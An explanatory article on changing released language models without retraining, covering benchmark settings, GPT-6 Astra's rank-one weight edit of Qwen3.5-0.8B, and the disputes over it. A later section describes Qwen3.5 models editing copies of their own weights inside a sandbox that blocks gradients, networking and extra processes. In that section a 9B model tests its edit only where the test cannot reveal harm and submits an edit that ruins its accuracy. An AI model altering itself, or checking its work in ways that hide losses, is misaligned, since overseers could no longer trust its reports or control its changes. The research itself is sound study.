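# Changing a released AI model without retraining: effects on capability, benchmark scores and provenance

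## What a released model consists of and what can be changed without retraining

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model continues a text. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Some changes involve further training, but many do not. For example, a person can rewrite a few weights, average the weights of two models, store the weights at lower precision, run some parts of the network twice, or alter the settings used to generate text. Any of these changes can raise or lower the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of grading the answers.

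Open-weight models are now close enough to the strongest commercial ones for changes to them to matter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Small models have many users too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted about three million downloads in one month for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with fewer than a billion weights from Qwen, a team at the Chinese company Alibaba. Several research groups modified this model in November 2026 and retested it under different settings, so the evidence on what changes its scores is unusually good.

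### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5-0.8B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up a row of 1,024 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries for each token throughout the computation.

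The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 24 in this model, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. In "the cup fell because it was wet", this is where the vector for "it" can pick up something about the cup. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector: each reads it, computes an output of the same length and adds that output to it. *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on the Anthropic paper that introduced this description in 2021, gives formulas for the two steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

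x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, h₁, h₂ and so on are the attention heads (units that work side by side in the attention block), and m is the MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a number for every token in the vocabulary, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

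The weights are the numbers in the matrices that perform these computations. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each MLP expands the vector to 3,584 values, called neurons, and then multiplies them by an output matrix of 1,024 rows and 3,584 columns, about 3.7 million numbers. Each column holds what one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active, so changing a column changes that neuron's contribution for every text the model processes. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports 873 million weights in the whole model, including 752 million in the language part (the model also accepts images).

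This design makes a model easy to modify, though the result may not work well. Every layer reads and writes a vector of the same length, so someone can skip a layer or run it twice, and the next layer will still receive an input of the right shape. Two models with the same architecture also have matrices of the same sizes in the same places, so someone can average them entry by entry.

### The parts of a release

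A checkpoint is one complete set of a model's weights, saved in files. A released model consists of a checkpoint and the smaller files and instructions that the developer publishes with it: a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and recommended settings. The weights take up nearly all the space. In PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct Files*, a listing for an older and smaller Qwen model, the weights take up 942 megabytes, the main tokenizer file 6.7 megabytes, the configuration 653 bytes and the default generation settings 242 bytes. However, a file's size is a poor guide to how much it affects a benchmark score.

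The configuration records details such as the number of layers, the length of the vector and the type of model, but it does not contain the code that runs the model. Wu (2026) explains in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that for well-known model types, the software library on the user's machine reads the type from the configuration and supplies its own code. Faster serving programs use their own code and conventions for number formats, attention and the encoding of word order. Two people with identical files can therefore run slightly different computations. A wrong value in the configuration can also spoil the answers of an intact checkpoint.

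The tokenizer has to match the embedding matrix, because the ID it assigns to each token selects the row the model uses. If a changed tokenizer splits "1234" into different pieces, the model receives vectors for that number that it may rarely have received in training, and its arithmetic may suffer.

The chat template is a short program that wraps a user's message in the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. In some models it also controls thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before its answer. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of structured reasoning, uses the template to set this mode for the Gemma and Qwen3.5 models, and lists the settings for each model it covers. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a paper on running a model's layers in altered orders, reports that applying the developer's template lowered accuracy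 on all six models it tested, mostly by a substantial amount. The test used 200 mathematics questions per model, with one worked example in the prompt. The result may not hold for ordinary conversation, but it shows that including or omitting the template can affect a model's measured accuracy.

The recommended settings determine how the software picks each token. Temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token, top-p and top-k exclude the least probable ones, and a presence penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. A token limit caps the length of the answer. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen recommends a limit of 32,768 tokens for most uses and 81,920 for benchmarks of very hard problems. Thinking mode is off by default, and Qwen warns that with it on, this model is more prone to getting stuck in loops than larger models in the same family.

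Neither mode scores higher on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, Qwen reports that the model scores 29.7 with thinking off and 42.3 with it on. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer, the model scores 52.1 with thinking off and 44.0 with it on.

Whoever runs a benchmark adds a further layer, the harness, which is the software and settings used to give the model problems and grade its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tabulated how the developers of open-weight reasoning models had tested them on one mathematics competition, and the frameworks, temperatures, top-p values and maximum answer lengths all differed. How much such differences affect scores depends on the model and the task. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*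 (2026), changing temperature and top-p moved the scores of four commercial models by at most 1.6 points on two benchmarks, BBQ and HellaSwag, and changing reasoning effort moved them by at most 4.2. Both benchmarks are multiple-choice, so models seldom reach the length limit. Settings can matter more when a small model writes long mathematical answers.

### Where retraining begins

Retraining means changing weights with an optimizer that follows gradients on data. The optimizer shows the model an example, calculates the direction in which a small change to each trainable weight would reduce the error (the gradient), moves each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is retraining on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Training an adapter is also retraining, because it uses gradients to set the weights it adds. LoRA, the common kind of adapter,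 leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains pairs of thin matrices whose products the software adds to them.

In a direct weight edit, someone calculates the new weights or writes them by hand. The editor may run the model on test sentences and inspect its internal values, since a forward pass computes an output without changing the weights. In the best-known recent case, researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rewrite weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B (Franzen, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, 2 November 2026). The edit used forward passes but no gradients, so it was not retraining.

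The number of weights changed does not determine whether a modification counts as retraining. Syed used gradients to find an edit of 140 weights in the same model, and also trained a LoRA adapter that altered 409 million. Both count as retraining, but the Astra edit, which changed 131,072 weights, does not.

*Self-WSP* (2026) is harder to classify. It describes a procedure in which a language model proposes edits to its own weights. An edit is kept only if the edited model solves enough additional practice questions over two batches, without doing worse on either. The procedure uses no gradients, so it counts as direct editing under the definition. But it repeatedly selects edits that raise the practice score, so it can fit a model to a test, as training can. Something similar happens when people who merge models try many mixing proportions and keep the one that scores best. The gradient-based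 definition is clear and easy to apply to a documented procedure, but it does not measure how strongly data shaped the outcome.

### Three kinds of change

Short of retraining, a modification can alter the weights, the computation that uses them, or only the conditions under which the model runs.

| What changes | Examples | What stays as released |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, by calculation | Direct weight edits; merging (combining checkpoints by arithmetic); quantization (using fewer bits per number) | Usually the layer order, tokenizer and template |
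| The order of computation | Running a block of layers twice; skipping layers | The weights |
| The settings | Thinking mode, temperature, token limit, chat template | The weights and the order of computation |

Comparing two weight files, or their hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents), will reveal an edited weight. The comparison normally won't reveal a repeated layer, which may exist only in the code that runs the model, and it won't reveal a different temperature.

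Activation steering fits best in the middle row, though imperfectly. It adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, which leaves the weights and the order of the layers unchanged but adds a step to the computation. Changing the weights can sometimes produce a similar effect. Syed added three fixed vectors to the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B as it ran and got 45.8% accuracy on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for a version with changed weights and 11.5% for the original. Inspecting only the weight files would have revealed the changed weights but not the added vectors.

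### Score, capability and elicitation

A benchmark score is the share of problems that a model answers correctly under a particular harness. A capability is something the model can do. It can't be measured directly, but a score is evidence about it. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, through a better prompt, better settings or a suitable modification.

Suppose a tester asks a model for 17 × 24 and allows it 200 tokens. After 60 tokens the model has written that the product is 408, but it keeps checking its work until it reaches the limit. The grader finds no final answer in the agreed format and marks the problem wrong. The tester then raises the limit, turns thinking mode off, or edits a few weights so that the model checks less, and the grader marks the same problem right. The score rises from 0 to 1, although the model could already multiply.

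Changing only the settings, and not the weights, can raise Qwen3.5-0.8B's benchmark score several times over. *Steering Out of the Loop* (Yang, Wang and Bai, 2026) tested the unedited model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. With thinking on, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model scored 7.6%, and 93% of its answers reached the limit while it was repeating itself. Of the few answers it finished, 98.6% were right, although these presumably came from the easier problems. The score was 17.6% at a temperature of 1.0, which the developer recommends, and 48.6% with thinking off and sampling settings suited to that mode.

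Raising the token limit does not always improve scores. When Yang and colleagues raised it to 81,920 tokens, the unedited model got 9.6% of its first answers right, against 9.4% when the same answers were cut at the lower limit, because a model in a loop keeps looping. The Astra-edited weights gained much more from a higher limit, scoring 6.7% in Syed's run with answers cut at about 4,000 tokens, 27.5% at 16,000 and 52.1% at 32,000. The last figure counts only finished answers; if the grader also accepts a correct answer from a text cut off at the limit, the same run scores 55.7%.

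Yang and colleagues say a modification can raise accuracy in two ways, by releasing ability or by adding it. Releasing ability makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while adding ability lets it solve new ones. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two, because it measures how often a model succeeds, not which problems it could solve with better settings or more attempts. They cite password-locked models as one case where the answer is known in advance, because researchers trained these models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the ability then appears without the password, the modification released it rather than added it. With an ordinary released model, nobody can be certain whether the ability was already there.

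Elicited gains are still real. A person who needs one correct answer is better off with a model that finishes its answers, whatever the reason. But a gain of this kind is not evidence that the model has learned something.

### Which object a published score describes

The provenance of a checkpoint is the documented or inferred history of who made it, what they built it from and how. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the documented part starts with a line on its model card (the page that describes a release) naming Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base as the model it came from. Provenance of this sort identifies a set of weights, but a benchmark score applies to those weights together with the software, mode, template, sampling settings, token limit and grader used to test them. *ArgGYM*, for example, evaluates 18 model variants as 42 separate configurations of model and reasoning setting.

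Published scores are often reported with less care about settings. The footnote to Qwen's table of language benchmarks gives a single set of sampling settings, with a top-p of 0.95 and a presence penalty of 1.5. For text with thinking off, the same page recommends a top-p of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 2.0, so a user who follows the recommendation won't reproduce the conditions behind the published thinking-off scores. Hugging Face's summary of evaluation results, also on that page, lists 11.9 for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 29.7 for MMLU-Pro. It doesn't mention that Qwen measured GPQA with thinking on and MMLU-Pro with thinking off.

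Comparing scores measured under different conditions can make a loss look like a gain. If a modified model scores 40 on MMLU-Pro with thinking on, it looks about ten points better than the 29.7 in the summary. A paired test gives the original and the modified model the same problems under the same conditions. In that test the original would score something near Qwen's thinking-on figure of 42.3, so the modified model's 40 would be a small loss.

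## Editing a small number of weights directly

The most closely studied direct weight edit is the one GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post published on 2 November, describes the edit and seven other experiments in which Astra read, repaired or wrote neural network weights. The four authors, all at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), released the edited weights and complete logs, so other researchers could rerun the edit, derive it in other ways and debate what it showed.

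### How Astra made the edit

The researchers asked Astra to make the model better at mathematics without training it. Astra worked in a Python session with the model's weights loaded and had no access to gradients. It could request up to 50 forward passes, each running the model on a batch of practice problems or on texts that Astra chose. The prompt gave one hint by mentioning looping as a possible issue, as *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it didn't say how to fix it.

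Astra confirmed from the model's answers that looping was a serious problem, then looked for a sign of it in the residual stream. It wrote four pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same piece of reasoning, but one made progress and the other went round in circles. Astra ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream vector of every token at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts, and scaled the difference to length one to get a direction, u. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, calls u the loop direction because the residual stream shifts along it when the model loops.

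Astra then looked for weights that write along u. For a column w of an MLP's output matrix W, which holds one neuron's contribution to the residual stream, the dot product uᵀw measures how far the column points along u, and so how strongly that neuron pushes the model towards looping. Astra changed the columns it had chosen by this rule:

w → w − α(uᵀw)u

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the column's original component along u is a = uᵀw, the new component is (1 − α)a, because u has length one. At α = 1 this is zero, so the column no longer pushes along u. At α = 6 it is −5a, so a neuron that used to push towards looping now pushes away from it five times as hard.

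An example using vectors with two entries instead of 1,024 shows what happens to the rest of the column. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (2, 1), so a = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. With α = 6, the edit subtracts 12u, which is (7.2, 9.6), and leaves (−5.2, −8.6). The new column's component along u is −10, as the formula predicts. The component at right angles to u does not change, so the edit preserves anything else the neuron contributed.

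Within a layer, every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector u, so the change to the whole matrix is uvᵀ, which has rank one. The vector v has one entry per column, equal to −α(uᵀw) for each edited column w and zero for the others. The final edit changed 64 columns in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19. Each column has 1,024 values, so the edit covers 64 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 weights. Takehi and colleagues give this as 0.016% of the model, which fits a rounded total of 800 million weights. It is 0.015% of the full 873 million.

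Astra settled on the columns and the value of α by trial and error, testing each version on practice problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K (a collection of grade-school word problems). Barry lists the main trials from the logs:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| No edit | about 9% |
| A random direction in place of u | 12.5% |
| α = 1 on all 3,584 columns | 33% |
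| α = 2 on all 3,584 columns | 43% |
| α = 3 on all 3,584 columns | 48% |
| α = 6 on 64 columns per layer | 55% |

Each trial used a fresh batch of problems, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The random direction is the most informative row because an edit along it left the model close to where it started, which shows that the effect depends on the direction and not only on disturbing these two layers. For the final edit, Astra picked the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text. Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength. It used its last 17 forward passes to retest an edit it had stopped changing.

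Syed compared the released weights with the originals and found the structure that the formula predicts. Only the two MLP output matrices differ, and in each a single direction accounts for almost all of the change. The directions in the two layers are similar, with a cosine of 0.85 (ignoring the sign, which doesn't affect the formula). After rounding to 16-bit numbers, 130,188 values differ from the original.

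Syed also found that, in the original model, the 64 edited neurons in each layer write 40–56% more along u on looping text than on text that finishes, so reversing them has more effect when the model is in a loop. On looping text, the edit reduced the cosine between the residual stream and u from 0.214 to 0.065 at layer 15 and from 0.244 to 0.099 at layer 19.

### What happened to the scores

Takehi and colleagues tested the original and the edited model with the same sampling settings and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry gives their results as follows:

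| | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Answers that hit the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited model | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

The last column shows MATH-500 scores. Other people have closely reproduced these scores. For example, Barry's run of the edited model scored 50.9% on MATH-500 and 68.2% on GSM8K.

On these figures, the whole gain on MATH-500 comes from the edited model finishing more of its answers. The share of finished answers rose by 60 points, from 7% to 67%, while the score rose by 40 points. Finished answers did not become more likely to be right. In Syed's run, the edited model finished 67.8% of its answers and got 76.8% of those right, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the original model got 98.6% of its finished answers right. The original model's figure comes from the few, presumably easier, problems on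 which it finishes.

Takehi and colleagues claim only that, in mathematics, the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". The apparent size of the gain depends on how well the original model does under more suitable settings, which is a separate dispute.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) also tests Gemma 3 270M, a Google model with 270 million weights that is bad at mathematics but rarely loops. Astra had the same tools and the same 50 forward passes but could not meaningfully improve the model, whose accuracy went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. The paper concludes that an edit can remove something that hides an ability but can't supply an ability that is missing.

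### Choosing the columns with a linear program

Astra spent most of the time choosing which columns to change and by how much. Barry noticed that this is a standard optimisation problem once u is known.

Let z be the list of activations of the 3,584 neurons in one MLP for one token. The original MLP adds Wz to the residual stream. The edited one adds Wz + (v·z)u, so the edit pushes each token along u by the amount v·z. A good v makes this amount clearly negative for tokens inside a loop and close to zero for tokens in productive reasoning. Both requirements are linear inequalities in v, so the problem can be written like this:

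minimise the sum of |vⱼ| over all columns j

subject to v·z ≤ −δ for every looping token

and −ε ≤ v·z ≤ ε for every productive token

Here δ is the smallest push Barry wants on looping tokens, and ε is the largest he will tolerate on productive ones. This is a linear program, a type of problem that ordinary software can solve without any code specific to neural networks. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries tends to make most of them exactly zero, so the solution determines which columns to edit as well as by how much.

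Suppose an MLP had only two neurons, with activations (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The optimal solution is v = (−0.5, 0), which pushes the looping token by −1 and the productive token by 0. It leaves the second column unchanged because that neuron is equally active on both tokens. In the real model no v satisfies every constraint, so Barry allowed violations but penalized them.

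He took the looping and productive tokens from the model's own answers, kept the two layers Astra had chosen, and limited the edit to eight columns per layer. He solved the problem once with Astra's direction u and once with a direction that involved no language model. For that second direction he used a simple repetition detector to label the tokens, and then took the difference between the two averages. He tested both edits on problems that he had not used for fitting or tuning:

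| | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

With Astra's direction, the linear program matches Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights. It takes a couple of solves of about a minute each, instead of about eight hours of search. With the detector's direction, it does slightly worse on mathematics but still gets most of the gain. The linear program is only partly an independent rediscovery, because Barry already knew from Astra's work which layers to edit and what kind of edit to look for.

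### The edit as activation steering

The term (v·z)u also connects the edit to an older technique, activation steering. In the simplest version of steering, a researcher adds the same amount of a chosen direction at every token. Wang and colleagues show that Astra's edit is a special case of a more flexible version, in which the amount depends linearly on the model's current activations. Someone could leave the weights as released, add (v·z)u at each token, and get the same output apart from rounding.

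This follows from the algebra alone, because any rank-one change to an MLP output matrix amounts to steering along one direction with a strength that varies from token to token. The equivalence shows what the edit does, but not how remarkable it was for Astra to find it. Wang and colleagues describe Astra as "acting like a clever researcher" and point to the steps it took. It prepared texts with and without a certain behaviour, computed a direction that separates them, chose places in the model to apply it, and tested the result. Researchers who work on steering have used this method for years.

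Seeing the edit as steering also suggests how to improve it. In Astra's rule, the numbers in v are fixed by how far each column already pointed along u. Wang and colleagues kept the direction but trained the vector that sets how strongly to steer, which they call a sensing vector. This made the edit more effective, but because it requires training, the improved version is no longer a direct weight edit.

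They found that computing u from short texts Astra had written itself worked substantially better than computing it from the model's real answers. Barry computed his detector's direction from real answers, and it scored about four points lower on mathematics, which is consistent with this finding, but slightly higher on IFEval. The short texts may work better because each pair differs in little besides the looping, while real answers also differ in subject, length and difficulty, but neither result establishes this.

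### The claim of "native" editing

Takehi and colleagues wrote that Astra fixed the model by "natively editing" its weights. They presented the edit as evidence that frontier models read and write weights "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms", and predicted that such models will soon optimise neural network weights in this way. The post spread widely, and most of the criticism was about the word "native".

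Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that the post mixes two kinds of experiment. Honnibal found three experiments in which Astra saw the raw weights as text, with no tools and no way to run the network, all on networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a real language model used Python, and in the Qwen experiment Astra could also run the model on batches of practice problems. Astra did not see what was wrong with Qwen3.5-0.8B just by looking at its weights, though a reader of the summary might think it did.

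In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argued that a competent human researcher would have done the same. To fix a model that loops, the researcher could write some texts that loop and some that don't, compare the residual streams, find the weights that contribute most to the difference, and weaken them until the loops stop. Goedecke was impressed by the result, but expects language models to help AI research mainly by improving training.

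For the Qwen edit, the logs support both objections. Astra measured a direction by running the model, then wrote a short program that calculated all 131,072 new values from that direction and a single strength. It did not read hundreds of millions of numbers or choose the new values individually. It then spent most of its forward passes checking which version worked. This counts as native editing only in a weak sense, because Astra chose the method and wrote the program itself, and used no gradient-based optimizer.

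The comparison with humans has little support, because the steps were already known and no human team attempted the same task under the same conditions. Tests against conventional algorithms gave mixed results. Barry's linear program chose the columns as well as Astra did. Syed used ordinary gradient training on 1,398 weights, which took minutes. Under the original experiment's settings, the resulting model scored 45.7% on MATH-500, against 52.1% with Astra's edit. That advantage of about six points depended on the model being able to write long answers. Adding a larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2%, although Syed chose that strength from three he tried on MATH-500 itself.

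One of the smaller experiments provides better evidence for native editing. Astra received a recording of one failure and the weights of a network that controlled a simulated car and kept failing to clear an obstacle. It changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, without tools. Maier reports that the network failed in all 256 episodes before the edit and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes after it. This is strong evidence about one task and one small network, but it doesn't show that the approach would work on a language model thousands of times larger.

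Astra's repair of Qwen is still an achievement. Astra diagnosed the problem, ran the experiments and made the repair with little help beyond the hint about loops, and Honnibal grants that models from a year or two earlier would have failed. *Edits Without Abilities*, a 2026 paper on editing a small vision-language model, cites two replications in which other frontier models found the same fix.

### How reliably the method works

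Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once at each budget of forward passes, and a larger budget did not always give a better edit. According to Maier, the model from the 25-pass run scored only 14.1% on MATH-500. It scored 39.9% on IFEval, compared with 49.0% for the model from the ten-pass run. With only one run per budget, nobody could tell how much of the 48.1% was due to a lucky search.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 more searches with Astra as the editor. They covered seven benchmarks and two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B and the larger Qwen3.5-9B, and allowed 50 forward requests in each search. Three of the searches had the same goal as the original experiment, improving the small model at mathematics:

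| Search | Values changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

All three edits changed the MLP output matrix of layer 23, which Astra's original edit had left alone. Edits in different parts of the model can therefore reduce the loops. The number of changed weights barely predicts the size of the gain, and the most successful of the three edits changed values in a single column. A search can also go badly, as the second one did.

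On other benchmarks, the small model improved most where loops were probably the main obstacle. Its score rose from 21.4% to 58.1% on IFEval, and from 1.4% to 18.5% on SciBench, a set of college-level science problems. The gain on GPQA Diamond was 4.4 points. Astra found no edit worth keeping for MMLU-Pro or for medical exam questions. The version that Astra had edited only for mathematics scored 21.5% on SciBench, more than the version it had edited for SciBench. This suggests that both edits repaired the same general fault rather than adding knowledge of their subjects.

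The 9B model had much less room to improve, since it already answered 97.7% of MATH-500 correctly. One candidate edit gained almost 30 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 points on the real test. Astra had already rejected it and kept the original weights, as it did in six of the 16 searches. The edits it kept for the 9B model gained 1.5 to 3 points. The smallest gain, on a scientific coding benchmark, was from 1.54% to 3.08%, which looks like one more solved problem.

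*Writing Weights or Training Them?*, a 2026 paper on spatial reasoning, reports five attempts to add a second gradient-free edit to Astra's released edit, none of which improved on the released edit alone. In one, Astra wrote the second edit, which changed 85,519 values. The model had solved 34 of 128 problems on one test and 69 of 200 on another before the second edit, and solved 31 and 65 after it. With a random change of matching size instead, it solved 26 and 67, so Astra's second edit was indistinguishable from noise.

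Some evidence suggests that direct edits can do more than remove an obstacle. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), frontier models edited the weights of weaker models to make them perform a task defined by sixteen examples. The edits that the frontier models finished were about as accurate as fine-tuning, and the sparsest changed only a few thousand weights. However, the editors could draw on their own knowledge of the task. When they used only the sixteen examples, only the strongest editor stayed close to the accuracy of fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the method adds "legibility, not accuracy", meaning that someone can read in the weights what the edit does, but the edited model is no more accurate than a fine-tuned one.

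### A model that edits itself

In the experiments described so far, a strong model edited a much weaker one. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead gave the 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 access to its own weights. They asked it to reduce the number of answers it lost to its main failure without lowering its accuracy.

A session begins with a diagnosis, in which the model answers practice problems and the software reports its accuracy, how many answers ran out of tokens or ended in repetition, and how often the finished answers were right. The model then works in turns. In each turn it writes a short rationale and either runs Python code that reads or replaces weights, generates answers to practice problems, or reads its own internal vectors on texts it chooses. It has 20 forward passes and 200 code runs. The model edits a second copy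 of itself, and its own weights stay unchanged. It can compare the two copies in a paired test that uses the same random seeds for both.

The software prevents training by switching gradients off and blocking optimizers. The Python session has no graphics processor and may not load a model, start another process or use the network, so the model can't run itself outside the 20 passes. The model also may not edit the input embedding, the last normalisation step or the output layer, or rescale a whole matrix, which could act like a change of temperature. The practice set has 3,000 mathematics problems, from which Fan and colleagues removed any that overlap with MATH-500 and several other benchmarks. They kept another 1,000 problems out of every session for the final tests.

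The model made its first successful edit in a session with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. Before the edit, 80.5% of its answers hit the limit, but 96% of those it finished were right. Its diagnosis was that its reasoning was sound but it failed to stop. It compared its internal vectors on finished and unfinished answers and first edited a late layer, where they differed most. Its tests showed that this made things worse. It then moved to layer 8, computed a direction from 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from what the layer's two output matrices write. This is the formula Astra used, with α = 0.05 instead of 6. Accuracy in the model's own tests rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On new problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

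Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit once on practice problems that the model could not read or use in any other way, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions with this safeguard, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the three submitted edits performed significantly better than the original model on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each. One raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points and the other by 6.6, from 57.2% to 63.8%.

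One version of *Self-WSP* used a much looser check, which let an edit stay if it gained a single correct answer over two batches of 32 questions. A gain that small can easily be luck, so Fan and colleagues' stricter test makes their results more convincing.

The 6.6-point gain came from a single edit, made in the eighth session. Although the model is described as getting better over eight sessions, every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before it, so the edits did not build on each other. Whether an edited model could edit itself again and gain more has not yet been tested.

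The 6.6-point edit was also very simple. Most layers of Qwen3.5 use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token. A number called the time-step bias affects how quickly this memory fades. The model raised it by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, making older text fade faster. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. In one example, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the token limit, while the edited model answered the same problem correctly.

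If 96% of finished answers were right in the model's own tests, as in the diagnosis, only about one answer in a hundred was both finished and wrong before the layer-8 edit. Correcting all of those would have added about one point, so at least six of the roughly seven points gained must have come from answers that had previously run out of tokens. The 6.6-point edit appears to have worked the same way, but the diagnosis at 4,096 tokens can't give an equally tight estimate for answers four times as long.

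#### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second task, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of the MLP output matrix in layer 30 (of 64) with random noise 200 times as large as the usual spread of the weights. The damaged copy solved none of the 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model did the editing, but it read and tested only the damaged copy's weights. The researchers told it only that some values had been corrupted.

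The model first edited the earliest layers, without success. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight in the layer-30 matrix was 1,397 times the median, while the ratio in every other matrix was about 162 or less. The model capped extreme values at 15 times the median in the layer-30 matrix and 19 others. The damaged model's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Fan and colleagues later applied only the layer-30 change and got 55.0%, so the model had found the right matrix, but its edits to the others had lowered accuracy.

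The repair also worked on images, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. Across six image benchmarks, the damaged copy scored 7.3% and the repaired copy 70.2%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's score. This is good evidence that the edit fixed the underlying fault and did not just fit the practice problems. But this fault was easier to find than the source of a loop in an undamaged model, because it had one cause and involved weights far outside the normal range.

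#### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues also gave the 2B, 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 the same task and tools. The 2B model made no edit, and only 10% of its code runs worked. The 4B model added random noise to its weights, and the edited copy solved nothing in the model's own tests. The model kept adding edits and withdrew them all only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that cut its score on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

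Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to improve itself in this way emerges with scale, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The 27B model also withdrew its edit in its session at that limit. It improved itself only in sessions with a 4,096-token limit, where tests were faster and it could run more of them. The smaller models had no such sessions. The repair task is a fairer comparison. The 4B and 9B models both submitted edits that left their damaged copies at zero accuracy, and only the 27B model recovered any.

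## Whether an edited model is better or only tested differently

In thinking mode, the original Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 7.9% on MATH-500 and the edited model scored 48.1%, on the same problems and with the same settings. This is a sound comparison for anyone who wants to use the model in that mode. It doesn't show that the edited model is better than the original at its best, because the original does far better at mathematics with thinking off than on. On 5 November Maier pointed out that the post did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping the loops, such as other sampling settings, but someone had made that comparison two days earlier.

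### The original model with thinking off

Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes the re-run, which GitHub user carlostoledo1891 posted as an issue in the repository that holds the experiment's logs. The user first repeated the published test of the unedited model and got almost the same result, a score of 7.2% with 93.1% of answers hitting the limit of 32,768 tokens. The user then turned thinking off, switched to the sampling settings that Qwen recommends for that mode, and kept the same token limit. The unedited model now scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on the rule for counting answers, and only six of 2,000 answers ran out of tokens.

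The range is wide for a single run, at 154 of the 2,000 answers. At most six of those can have run out of tokens, so the rest must depend on how the grader treats finished answers (for example, whether it accepts a correct result in the wrong format). The edited model's 48.1% falls inside this range, so the counting rule alone can determine whether it looks better or worse than the unedited model.

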